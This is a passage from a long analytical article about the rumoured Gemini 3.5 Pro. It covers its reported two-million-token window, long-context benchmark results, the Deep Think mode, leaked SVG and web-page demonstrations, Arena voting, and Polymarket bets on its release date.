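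The same guide advises developers not to send tokens that the model doesn't need. The second million tokens would have been useful for material that is between one and two million tokens long, hard to search, and worth several dollars a question. Such material exists, particularly in law and software, but most people don't use Gemini for it.

### Earlier Gemini windows

Google reached its earlier two-million-token window in stages. The first Gemini models accepted 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised this to one million in early 2024. In Google's *What is a long context window?*, a team member recalls going from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then one million, and "just recently, 10 million tokens in our internal research".

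Google announced a two-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro at its conference in May 2024, at first only for selected developers. 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024) reported that Google opened it to all developers in late June, while paying users of the Gemini app got one million tokens. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertised Gemini as the first model to accept one million tokens, "and now 2 million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro".

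After the experimental version of 2.0 Pro, Google went back to a limit of one million tokens, and Gemini 4 has the same limit. The two-million-token window, the most eye-catching feature in the July reports, was one Google had sold two years earlier and then dropped.

Google has not explained why. The cost of very long prompts is an obvious possible reason, and few customers may have wanted them.

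### Whether it would have been the largest on sale

Codersera called the expected window "the largest of any production frontier model in May 2026". This was only just true among the best-known companies' main models.

Until May, xAI sold two models with windows of the same size, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast. Sim's *xAI models*, a catalogue for developers, listed Grok 4.1 Fast with a two-million-token window and a starting price of $0.20 per million tokens, at which a full prompt would cost 40 cents. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company retired both models on 15 May, 13 days before Codersera published its guide. xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)* page listed a window of one million tokens for that more powerful model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had windows of about a million tokens, even in their extended versions.

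Codersera's claim depends on the word "frontier," because other models had advertised larger windows. Meta had advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025 that was still available to download in 2026 but was by then far behind the best models. In May, Subquadratic attracted attention with a 12-million-token window, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026), but that figure was for a research model. The production model Subquadratic described at the time was called SubQ 1M-Preview.

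If Google had released 3.5 Pro in July with a two-million-token window, it would have had the largest window among the leading companies' models at the time. Its window would still be larger than those of several of their newer models. In August, Sim listed Grok 4.6 at 500,000 tokens, and in November EconoTimes (2026) reported that another catalogue listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at one million. But 3.5 Pro would no longer have the largest window on sale, because Subquadratic launched Savant on 2 December with four million.

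## How well models use very long texts

The size of a context window determines only how much text a model accepts. A model could accept all seven Harry Potter books and still answer a question about the fourth using a vaguely similar scene from the second.

Long-context benchmarks test whether a model can find, connect or reason over information spread through a very long input. The results depend heavily on the test. At one million tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored over 99% on an easy test in 2024, while the much better Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26% on a harder one in 2026.

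### From one planted sentence to a whole novel

The easiest kind of test is the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one out-of-place sentence in a long document and asks about it. For example, the tester might add "Marta keeps her passport in the blue teapot" to a novel about whaling and ask, "Where does Marta keep her passport?" Anyone could find the answer by searching the file for "passport". A model can use a similar shortcut, because the question shares words with the hidden sentence and nothing else in the novel resembles either.

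Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) is a harder test that removes the second advantage. The model receives a very long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. Several of the requests are nearly identical. For example, the user might ask for a poem about a lighthouse eight times among hundreds of other requests. At the end, the model has to copy the fifth lighthouse poem. A word search would find all eight poems, but the model would still have to count them to identify the fifth. The score measures how closely the copy matches the correct poem.

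NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the planted sentence share. The planted sentence might be "Marta grew up a few streets from the Sagrada Família," and the question might be "Which character has lived in Barcelona?" Searching for "Barcelona" finds either nothing or an unrelated mention of the city, so the model has to connect the church with Barcelona. Most models do that easily when the sentence stands alone, so any drop in accuracy in a long document comes from the length.

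Questions about a whole novel or codebase are the hardest, and the closest to what customers want. The answer to "Does Marta forgive her brother before she learns who sold the house?" may depend on five scenes hundreds of pages apart, none of which contains the word "forgive". A programmer might ask what else will break if one function changes. These tests take a lot of work to write because somebody has to know the material well. They also need new books, since a model may have learned the plot of a famous one in training.

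### The experiments of 2023 to 2025

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. Models received a question with 20 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and the experiment varied that passage's position. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle of a prompt only a few thousand tokens long.

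A year later, Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini 1.5* (2024) that Gemini 1.5 Pro found a single planted sentence more than 99.7% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. When asked to find 100 planted items, it found only a little over 60% of them at that length.

Hsieh, Sun, Kriman and colleagues (2024), mostly at Nvidia, built RULER, a wider set of 13 tasks. Some require a model to follow a chain of references, and others to find the most frequent words in a text. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, and its score fell only from 96.7% at 4,000 tokens to 94.4% at 128,000.

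The same model did far worse on NoLiMa (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025). Its score fell from 92.6% on very short texts to 48.2% at 32,000 tokens, less than 2% of its two-million-token window. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem either, as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 dropped from 99.9% to 31.1% on the hardest questions.

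*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on recent novels. People who had read the books wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would give 25%. Human readers scored about 97%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%.

All these models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of what a flagship could do in July 2026. But later models still did much worse on hard tests than on easy ones. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa, Mitamura and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could classify many entries and then count or compare them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, a length at which models routinely found a single planted sentence.

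### Google's own scores

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has mostly used MRCR for its long-context scores. The current version has eight similar items. The table gives the results from Google DeepMind's model cards and product pages.

| Model | Date | Up to 128,000 tokens (average) | At one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | June 2025 | 58.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 67.2% | 22.1% |
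| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 91.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 97.0% | Not given |

LLM Stats, a company that compares AI models, wrote on its blog that 3.5 Flash had fallen 7.6 points below 3.1 Pro on this test. Google's model card for 3.5 Flash confirms the figure, but only at 128,000 tokens. At one million, Flash was 0.3 points ahead, which is practically a tie. LLM Stats considered a lower score unsurprising because Flash traded some raw knowledge for skill at agent work. That may explain the gap at 128,000 tokens, but not why it disappeared at one million, where long-context skill matters most.

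Both models were poor at one million tokens. A model that found all eight poems and then picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. A score of 26% is only about twice that. (The comparison is rough, because the score measures similarity and isn't a simple count of right answers.)

The two columns also measure different things. According to Google DeepMind's notes on how it tested 3.5 Flash, the figure for 128,000 tokens is cumulative, so it includes shorter prompts, while the figure for a million is "pointwise", so it covers only prompts of the full length. A model that scored 95% at 16,000 tokens, 90% at 32,000, 80% at 64,000 and 60% at 128,000 would average 81%, even though it failed 40% of the time at the longest length. Some of the apparent drop between the columns therefore happened before 128,000 tokens.

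Changing the test can affect a score more than changing the model. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a score of 82.9% at one million tokens on the original version of MRCR. A month later, the page for the next preview listed 16.4% on the new version with eight similar items. The change of test almost certainly explains most of the drop. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought that Google had nearly solved the problem.

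Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model card published on 21 July 2026, gives that model 54.0% at one million tokens, double the previous score. The card repeats the earlier figures for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test. Google may have used the methods behind this improvement in 3.5 Pro, but it published nothing to show that. The next card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, has no figure for a million tokens. It gives 97.0% at 128,000 tokens, which leaves little room for improvement at that length.

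For Gemini 4, Google switched to another test, GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. The prompt is a long list of links between points with meaningless names. The model has to start at one point, follow the links step by step and list the points it reaches. If A leads to B and C, and B leads to D, then D is two steps from A, even though the list has no direct link between them. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 gives scores on prompts of 256,000 to one million tokens: 84.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.8%.

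Progress on this test has been very fast. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* leaderboard, with results from earlier in 2026, ranks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0% and lists GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. Those scores cover a slightly different range of text lengths, so they aren't strictly comparable with Carbon's, but Carbon's lead is too large for the difference to matter much.

GraphWalks requires a model to combine facts from all over a long prompt, which a needle test doesn't. But the names match exactly at every step, so a short program could solve it perfectly. Carbon's 96.2% is good evidence that the model can follow long chains of links, but weaker evidence that it would notice an unreliable narrator. Google's page has no MRCR score for either Gemini 4 model, so neither can be compared directly with 3.1 Pro or 3.5 Flash. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, the subject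 of Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), but no long-context score for it is known.

### Why accuracy falls with length

Researchers have proposed several causes, and probably more than one is at work.

The position of information in a long text can affect how well a model uses it. In a transformer, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the opening of a text influences everything after it. Text near the end benefits because the words that matter most to a sentence are usually close by, and models learn to favour nearby words. Text in the middle has neither advantage, which fits the results of *Lost in the Middle*. But *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models by the search database company Chroma, found no notable effect of position on a simple needle test. The models still became less reliable as the input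 grew.

Distracting passages are another cause. In Chroma's tests, adding one sentence that resembled the right answer lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. In another experiment, the models answered questions about a user's past chats clearly better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells a way to find relevant passages, so it benefits from this result, but independent studies have similar findings.

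The arithmetic of attention suggests why even dull, irrelevant text might do harm. The model turns its comparison scores into weights by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 and each of *n* other tokens scores 0. The relevant token's weight is then

*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n*)

With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token's weight is about 96%. With a million, it is about 2%, so the token barely affects the average. To get back to 96%, its score would have to rise from 10 to about 17. This is only an illustration, since real models have many attention heads and can learn to produce sharper scores. But it shows why a model that works well on short texts won't necessarily work as well on long ones.

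The third proposed cause is training data. Most web pages, articles and chats are short, and even a long document contains few examples of connections between distant tokens. For example, a text of 10,000 tokens has 9,900 pairs of tokens that are 100 apart, 100 pairs that are 9,900 apart, and none that are 100,000 apart. Long texts with good questions and answers are even rarer, because people have to write them or companies generate them.

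An, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* by training a small open model on artificial questions whose answers lay in short passages at random places in long texts. The model's weakness with information in the middle of long texts largely disappeared, so at least that part of the problem came from training rather than the model's design. Its score on questions about real stories rose modestly, from 23.5 to 26.9 points.

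Input length may also reduce performance by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian, Ronanki and colleagues gave five models mathematics, coding and other problems with a lot of extra text. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could recite all the relevant facts perfectly. It still fell when the researchers replaced the extra text with blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Better search inside the context window wouldn't fully fix the problem either.

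### Better models, rereading and notes

The models have since improved. Gemini's score at one million tokens on the eight-item MRCR test more than tripled between June 2025 and July 2026, and most of the studies that reported poor results used models from before that rise. NoLiMa's figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, are two generations out of date as evidence about a flagship model of July 2026.

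Google computed the scores itself, which weakens the evidence of improvement. However, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, links to the full MRCR data so that others can reproduce the results. Publishing the data also makes it easier for developers to train a model on very similar exercises, which could raise its score more than its ability to read a contract.

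Another reply is that a model doesn't have to read everything at once. People who study a long book take notes and go back to earlier chapters, and an agent can do the same. Du and colleagues found that a simple version of this helps a little. They told GPT-4o to write out the relevant facts before solving the problem, which put those facts right next to the answer, and its score on RULER rose by up to four points.

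In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept the long text outside the context window, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text and cut it into pieces, calls copies of itself to read the pieces, and combines their answers. This raised GPT-5's score on the Oolong counting questions from 44% to 56.5%. The method also worked on inputs up to about 100 times longer than the model's window. A customer with a two-million-token archive could therefore have used a model with an ordinary window, and might have got better answers.

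Notes and retrieval can both lose important details, and an agent's record of its own work can become too long to use well. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon. Once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. The Gemini Team called this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that an agent may need to summarise and discard its history long before the window is full, which would leave most of a two-million-token window unused.

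### What a buyer of Gemini 3.5 Pro would have had to measure

A publisher or law firm that wanted to know in July 2026 whether 3.5 Pro could read very long books well would first have needed a score at the full two million tokens. An average over shorter prompts could have hidden a sharp drop in performance near the limit, and a score at one million wouldn't have covered the half of the window that was supposedly new.

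The test would also have needed difficult questions about unfamiliar material, such as new or unpublished books, with answers that depend on several distant passages and wording that doesn't reveal where to look. It would have made sense to ask the same questions in three other ways. Asking them without the book shows how much the model already knows or can guess. Asking them with only the relevant pages shows how well it answers when length isn't a problem. Asking an agent that searches the book shows whether the large window is worth paying for. If the model scored 85% with the relevant pages, 60% with the whole book and 80% as an agent, the buyer would have little reason to fill the window.

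A few impressive examples wouldn't have been enough to show how well the model uses very long texts. With 200 questions and a score of 70%, the margin of error is about six points either way, and larger if many of the questions concern the same book. At Codersera's rumoured prices, 200 full prompts would have cost $800 to $1,200, which is cheap for a law firm choosing a system it will rely on.

Nobody is known to have published any such measurement for 3.5 Pro, or even a needle test. In late November, *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, still had no entry for the model. The index is incomplete, since it also lacks a separate entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which does have a published long-context score. The leaked demonstrations of 3.5 Pro showed drawings and web pages, which don't require a long input. Outsiders had no general access to the model, so they couldn't run the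 public MRCR test on it.

The best available guide was therefore how Google's released models had performed. When reports of a two-million-token window spread on 6 July, the highest score Google had published for any of those models on the eight-item test at one million tokens was 26.6%.

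## The claimed Deep Think mode and the coding demonstrations

In July, users of X posted drawings and web pages that they said Gemini 3.5 Pro had made, but nobody published evidence for the claimed two-million-token window. The Deep Think claim needed less proof because Google had been selling a mode of that name for almost a year.

### What Deep Think already was

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025 as an "enhanced" reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wiggers (2025) reported in *‘Deep Think’ boosts the performance of Google’s flagship Google Gemini AI model* that the mode let the model consider several answers before responding, but that Google was vague about how it worked. When Google added the mode to the Gemini app that August, it explained in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that the model generates many ideas at once, considers them side by side, and revises or combines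 them before answering. Google also gave the model more time to think and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach it to use that time well.

Exploring several lines of reasoning helps because a model that follows only one can make an early mistake and never recover. If a single attempt solves a hard problem 30% of the time, eight independent attempts would include at least one correct solution 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). The real gain is smaller, since the model still has to recognise the correct solution, and the same misunderstanding can spoil all eight attempts. Eight attempts also need about eight times the computation. Google hasn't disclosed how many lines of reasoning Deep Think explores or how it chooses between them.

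That cost probably explains the restrictions on the mode. When 9to5Google (2025) covered the December version, only subscribers to the Ultra plan, priced at $250 a month, could use it in the app. Google also requires users to be 18 or older, limits how often they can use the mode, and calls it experimental, meaning Google may withdraw it without notice. An answer can take several minutes, so the app sends a notification when it is ready.

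Google released a version of Deep Think based on Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) described it as exploring "multiple hypotheses simultaneously". A major upgrade followed in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used it to check a technical paper and that it found a subtle logical flaw human reviewers had missed.

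Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares the February version of Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%. Deep Think accounts for only part of that gap, because the February version runs on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already much better at these puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools |
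|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | 45.1% (with code execution) | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | 48.4% |

Deep Think added about four points on Humanity's Last Exam in both generations. On both tests, 3.1 Pro without Deep Think beat the previous generation with it. Customers therefore had more reason to care how good 3.5 Pro was than whether it had Deep Think.

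Deep Think may help more in competition mathematics. The February version scored 81.5% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 14.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind gives no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Deep Think was only half a point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

### Whether the July claim described anything new

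IT之家 reported that 3.5 Pro would introduce a "brand-new" Deep Think mode. Google's last three Pro models (2.5, 3 and 3.1) had each come with the mode, so anyone could have predicted without a leak that 3.5 Pro would have it too.

Geeky Gadgets' report, as AInauten News summarised it, described a "Deep Think Reasoning Layer" for logic, mathematics and multi-step tasks. Google describes Deep Think as a way of running and training a model, although "layer" makes it sound like a new part of the network. Nobody published anything to suggest that Deep Think would work differently in 3.5 Pro.

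None of the July reports said that Google planned to sell Deep Think to every developer or include it in a cheaper subscription. Either change would have been new. In February, Google let only selected researchers, engineers and businesses use the mode through the API.

### The card reader and the web pages

The best-known demonstration was a drawing of a payment card reader. The prompt asked for a minimalist SVG in isometric style (at an angle, without perspective). In the screenshot, Gemini 3.5 Pro supposedly drew it better than "Claude Fable 5 High", Anthropic's model at a high reasoning setting. IT之家 did not give the Gemini model's reasoning setting.

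卜 collected more examples from developers on X, who praised the colours and layout of the web pages and reported that the model could produce a complete page from a one-sentence prompt. One developer got an SVG portrait that closely resembled Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Gemini at Google. Some fans said the model was "mogging" its rivals, slang for completely outclassing them. The headline of the Wallstreetcn article likewise described Gemini as crushing Fable 5 at front-end work (the part of a website that users see), but the article itself reported that Gemini was slightly ahead in mood and atmosphere.

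The leak that AInauten News summarised also credited the model with skill at 3D modelling, but the summary gives no example.

### Why people test models with SVG

An SVG file is a list of shapes with their positions and colours. For example, this line draws a red circle with a radius of 40 units:

`<circle cx="100" cy="100" r="40" fill="red"/>`

To draw a card reader, a model has to write dozens of such lines and position the keypad on the case using only the numbers. It usually can't render the drawing to check it before answering. The test works on any language model, even one that can't generate images.

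Simon Willison made this kind of test popular by asking new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The test takes one short prompt, the result is funny, and anyone can see whether the pelican is sitting on the bicycle or floating above it. A programmer can also read the code. Willison liked the tidy structure and helpful comments in the code for Gemini 2.5 Flash's drawings.

Google had been promoting this skill for months. It advertised better SVG animation when it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Willison (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. That model reasoned for more than five minutes before drawing its pelican. The claim that the next Pro drew even better is therefore quite believable. But advertising the skill also gives Google a reason to train for it, and a model can become very good at drawing isometric card readers without becoming a much better programmer.

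A single drawing is a crude measure even of a model's ability to draw. In May, Willison (2026) gave the pelican prompt to several versions of one small model, compressed to different sizes, and found no relation between quality and size. The smallest version drew the best bicycle. All the drawings were terrible, so the test may still separate good models from bad ones, but it couldn't rank these versions.

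Reasoning settings can also affect a result. Google said in 2025 that Deep Think improved both the look and the function of web pages. When the Gemini 4 models came out, Willison made a grid of pelicans drawn by three models at three levels of effort. The July demonstrations included no such comparison, so nobody could tell how much of their quality came from extra thinking time.

A good drawing or web page is also weak evidence of how well a model handles other programming tasks. A page can look finished while its search box does nothing. Building a card reader doesn't test a model's ability to read other people's code, find the causes of bugs or make changes without breaking anything else, which take up much of a professional programmer's time.

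### How Arena works

Arena hides the models' names until the user votes for one of the two answers. mejba.me describes a typical battle in which the user requests a 3D model of a PlayStation controller. One answer looked like "a melted bar of soap", while the other had good proportions and thumbsticks that rotated.

Arena combines many such votes into a score for each model. The difference *d* between two scores corresponds to an expected share of wins for the stronger model:

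1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In late July, the front-end leaderboard ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first with 1,677 points and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash twelfth with 1,537, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini跌出全球排名前十* (2026). By the formula, that 140-point gap means that Kimi should win 69% of their battles and Gemini 3.6 Flash should win 31%, which is enough to make a flattering video from its wins alone. A single win over Fable 5 is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better.

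Even a few hundred votes leave a lot of uncertainty. If two models each win half of 200 battles, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is nearly 50 points either way.

The blind vote protects against favouritism because users don't know which company's model they are voting for, but it is much less effective once people look for a particular unreleased model, recognise its style and save only its best answers.

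### What an unnamed entry can show

AI companies sometimes test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unannounced features, reported on two such models, Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, in *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena*. The site said they might be a new Gemini 3 Flash or the final version of Gemini 3 Pro, which are quite different products.

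An entry like this can show that somebody is testing a model and how the model answers a few prompts. The model's release name is usually a guess, and the company may change or drop the model. mejba.me warned in July that the community's names were almost always guesswork, and listed a "Gemini 3.5 Flash High" and a "Gemini 3.6" or "Gemini 4 Flash" as other models that Google was supposedly testing. Google released a Gemini 3.6 Flash two weeks later. With several similar models in testing, somebody could easily have credited 3.5 Pro with another model's drawing.

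But these sightings can be informative. On 7 February, TestingCatalog's *A new Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint spotted in A/B testing* (2026) reported that an unidentified Gemini version was very good at user interfaces and SVG. Google released 3.1 Pro 12 days later and advertised its SVG animation. The tip about its strengths was right, though nobody has shown that the two were the same model.

### The sightings of 3.5 Pro

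Rumours about test versions began before Google announced the model. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* (2026) summarises a Chinese report of 15 May that a new Gemini version might have the internal code name Cappuccino. The evidence consisted of users' screenshots, anonymous test results and unnamed sources. In late June, Business Insider's sources said that some users could try 3.5 Pro on Arena, which remains the best evidence that the model was available there.

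The card reader screenshot followed on 6 July. IT之家 didn't explain how the person behind the account knew which model had made the drawing.

The same X account, @HarshithLucky3, also posted a screenshot and said that 3.5 Pro had appeared on Arena but was removed after 30 minutes, which left time for only one SVG test. IT之家 recalled this on 11 August in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article on the news portal ifeng (凤凰网).

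IT之家 dates the half-hour appearance to July without naming a day, and a date of 31 July has also circulated. The single SVG test fits the card reader of 6 July, but the account posted two videos of the model's front-end work soon afterwards, which would be odd if it had managed only one test. The videos may have used other people's results, or the half-hour appearance may have been a separate one at the end of the month.

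Google is not known to have confirmed any of these entries. A quick removal could mean that Google had put up a model by mistake, but it could also mean that a short planned test had ended or that the model had been mislabeled.

### How picking the best attempt misleads

Even if every picture really came from 3.5 Pro, people chose which ones to post, and that choice can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two models draw equally well. A fan of one runs a prompt five times, keeps the best drawing, and compares it with a single attempt by the other. Each of the six drawings is equally likely to be the best, and five come from the fan's favourite, so the favourite will win five times out of six, or 83% of the time.

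The apparent gap can be large. If both models' drawings average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five will average about 72 and the best of 20 about 79. (This assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.)

Deep Think also benefits from choosing among several attempts, but the model makes the choice, so the customer gets the chosen answer every time. By contrast, someone who buys the model after seeing a fan's best drawing will mostly get average ones.

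If the half-hour story is true and its one test was the card reader, @HarshithLucky3 couldn't have picked the best of several attempts, which makes the drawing somewhat better evidence than the rest. It could still have been selected afterwards, because people share impressive drawings and ignore dull ones. If 100 honest users each made one drawing with the model in the example, the best one would score about 85 on average, and it would be the most likely to reach a news site.

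A fair comparison would have used the same prompts for every model, fixed the number of attempts and the reasoning settings in advance, and published all the results. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes something close to this for 3D scenes, a leaderboard with 55 tasks on which Fable 5.2's score has a 95% confidence interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are two points apart, much too close to separate. Since 55 tasks aren't enough to rank those two models, the single card reader demonstration can't rank Gemini and Fable.

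### The leakers' own reservations

The people who leaked the demonstrations did not claim that 3.5 Pro was the best model overall. The leaker whom 卜 quoted on its weakness at agent tasks thought it also lost to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on long jobs, and 卜 said the same of large codebases. Because these sources were enthusiastic about the model, their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

Horsey's June story about weak coding and reasoning had also put the model behind these two rivals on long tasks. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both stories drew largely on the Universe of AI channel and may have had the same informant. It is also unclear how anyone could have made the comparison in June. On 6 July the Chinese press still expected OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 later that week, so a month earlier the comparison would have required access to two unreleased models, or leaked scores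 for both. Better-placed reporting in mid-July did also suggest a problem with coding. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) relayed that coding was one reason for the model's delay.

A model can draw well and still fail at long jobs. A web page takes one answer, and a small mistake may only leave a button crooked. An agent repairing a large program may take 100 steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. A company paying for the repairs would quickly notice that difference, which nobody could see in a drawing of a card reader.

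## The reported date of 17 July and what Google released instead

Nobody has produced evidence that Google gave 17 July as the launch date of Gemini 3.5 Pro, in public or to its partners. Google did not launch the model that day. Its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, reached customers in October.

### Where the date came from

Google's only public statement on timing came in May, when it said "next month". By mid-July it had not given a date. Around then, Search Engine Journal checked the Gemini API release notes and found no entry for 3.5 Pro. Google had added an entry on 6 July, the day the reports spread, but it was about letting developers view logs of their requests.

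A private date is harder to rule out. Google was testing the model with partners in July, and a company may well tell its testers roughly when it hopes to launch. But no partner has publicly confirmed the date, and no email or slide showing it has become public. In its statement of 16 July, the day before the supposed launch, Google mentioned the partners but gave no date.

The posts and videos of 6 July are the earliest known reports of the date, but people were betting on it by 1 July. That day, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance of a launch on 17 July at 33%, according to Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released*, which tracks the site's prices. The chance had risen almost 13 percentage points in a day. The next most likely of the days Orrery listed was 15 July, at 13%. Trading in 17 July came to about $4,000, and there was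 none in the other listed days.

So five days before the leaks of 6 July, somebody already had a reason to pick Friday 17 July. The reason may have been real information from Google, or it may have been a rumour or a hunch, since a few thousand dollars is enough to move a market this small. The leakers could even have got the date from Polymarket.

By September, Shao could describe the flagship as "repeatedly delayed". The dates it had missed by then were of very uneven quality:

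| Date | Who gave it | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| June | Google | Pichai's keynote and the company's blog post of 19 May |
| July | Business Insider | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | Traders, then an X account and YouTube channels | No known source |
| 23 August | Unclear | No known source |

June was the only release date Google promised. Counting mid-July as one of three missed deadlines treats a rumour as a company announcement.

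### What the betting prices meant

People read the price of a Polymarket contract as a probability because the contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who pays 62 cents breaks even in the long run if such events happen 62% of the time.

The site ran two sorts of market on "the next Google Gemini Pro model". One asked whether Google would release it by a given deadline, and the other asked on which day. A copy of Polymarket's *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released by...?* from about 12 June has these prices for the deadlines:

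| Deadline | Price as a probability | Chance of a release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 14% | About 14% |
| 26 June | 58% | 44% |
| 30 June | 87% | 29% |
| 31 July | 97% | 10% |

That left 3% for a later release or no release at all, so traders evidently believed Pichai.

Also in mid-June, FindSkill.ai gave a much lower figure for 30 June, "roughly 50–55%". It didn't name the market, so either the price fell by more than 30 points within days or the number came from somewhere else.

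The best-known estimate of the chance of a 17 July launch, 62%, comes from CometAPI, which attributed it to Polymarket in mid-July. CometAPI also used the market price as its reason for calling 17 July the target date. This is circular, because if traders buy after reading a leak on X, the price already reflects the leak and isn't independent evidence for it. The same article reported a newer leak that Google had delayed the launch until August, which is hard to reconcile with a 62% chance of a launch two days later.

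The markets' rules required Google to make the model available to the general public. The July partner tests did not count, because the rules excluded "a closed beta or any form of private access". A stray model name on one of Google's web pages did not count either. However, any new Gemini model with "Pro" in its name could qualify, and the rules said that moving the existing 3.1 Pro from preview to general availability might also qualify. The price was therefore, if anything, a little too high as an estimate of the chance that 3.5 Pro would be released. It also did not indicate whether the model would have a two-million-token window or Deep Think, because the markets would have paid out for a Pro model without either.

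A small difference in a market's wording could change its outcome. Accrue's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* describes another market, in which any product named Gemini 3.5 would count. The release of 3.5 Flash on 19 May appears to satisfy that rule, but it did not count for bets on Pro.

Some of the single-day contracts attracted so little money that one person could move the price with a modest bet, so their prices are weak evidence of a consensus. By 1 July, people had traded only $658 in total on a launch "on or prior to July 1". On 29 June, that contract's price fell by almost 18 points in an hour, then later jumped from 2 cents to 22 within an hour. The deadline market was larger, with nearly $60,000 by the time of the June copy.

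Orrery recorded on 23 July that Polymarket had settled the contract for 19 July as "No". The contract for 17 July must have settled the same way, since only one day could win and traders were still trading contracts for later days. By then they put the chance of a release by 31 July at 6%, down from 97% in June. They now favored 7 August, which Orrery listed at 62%, but Google released no Pro model by that date either.

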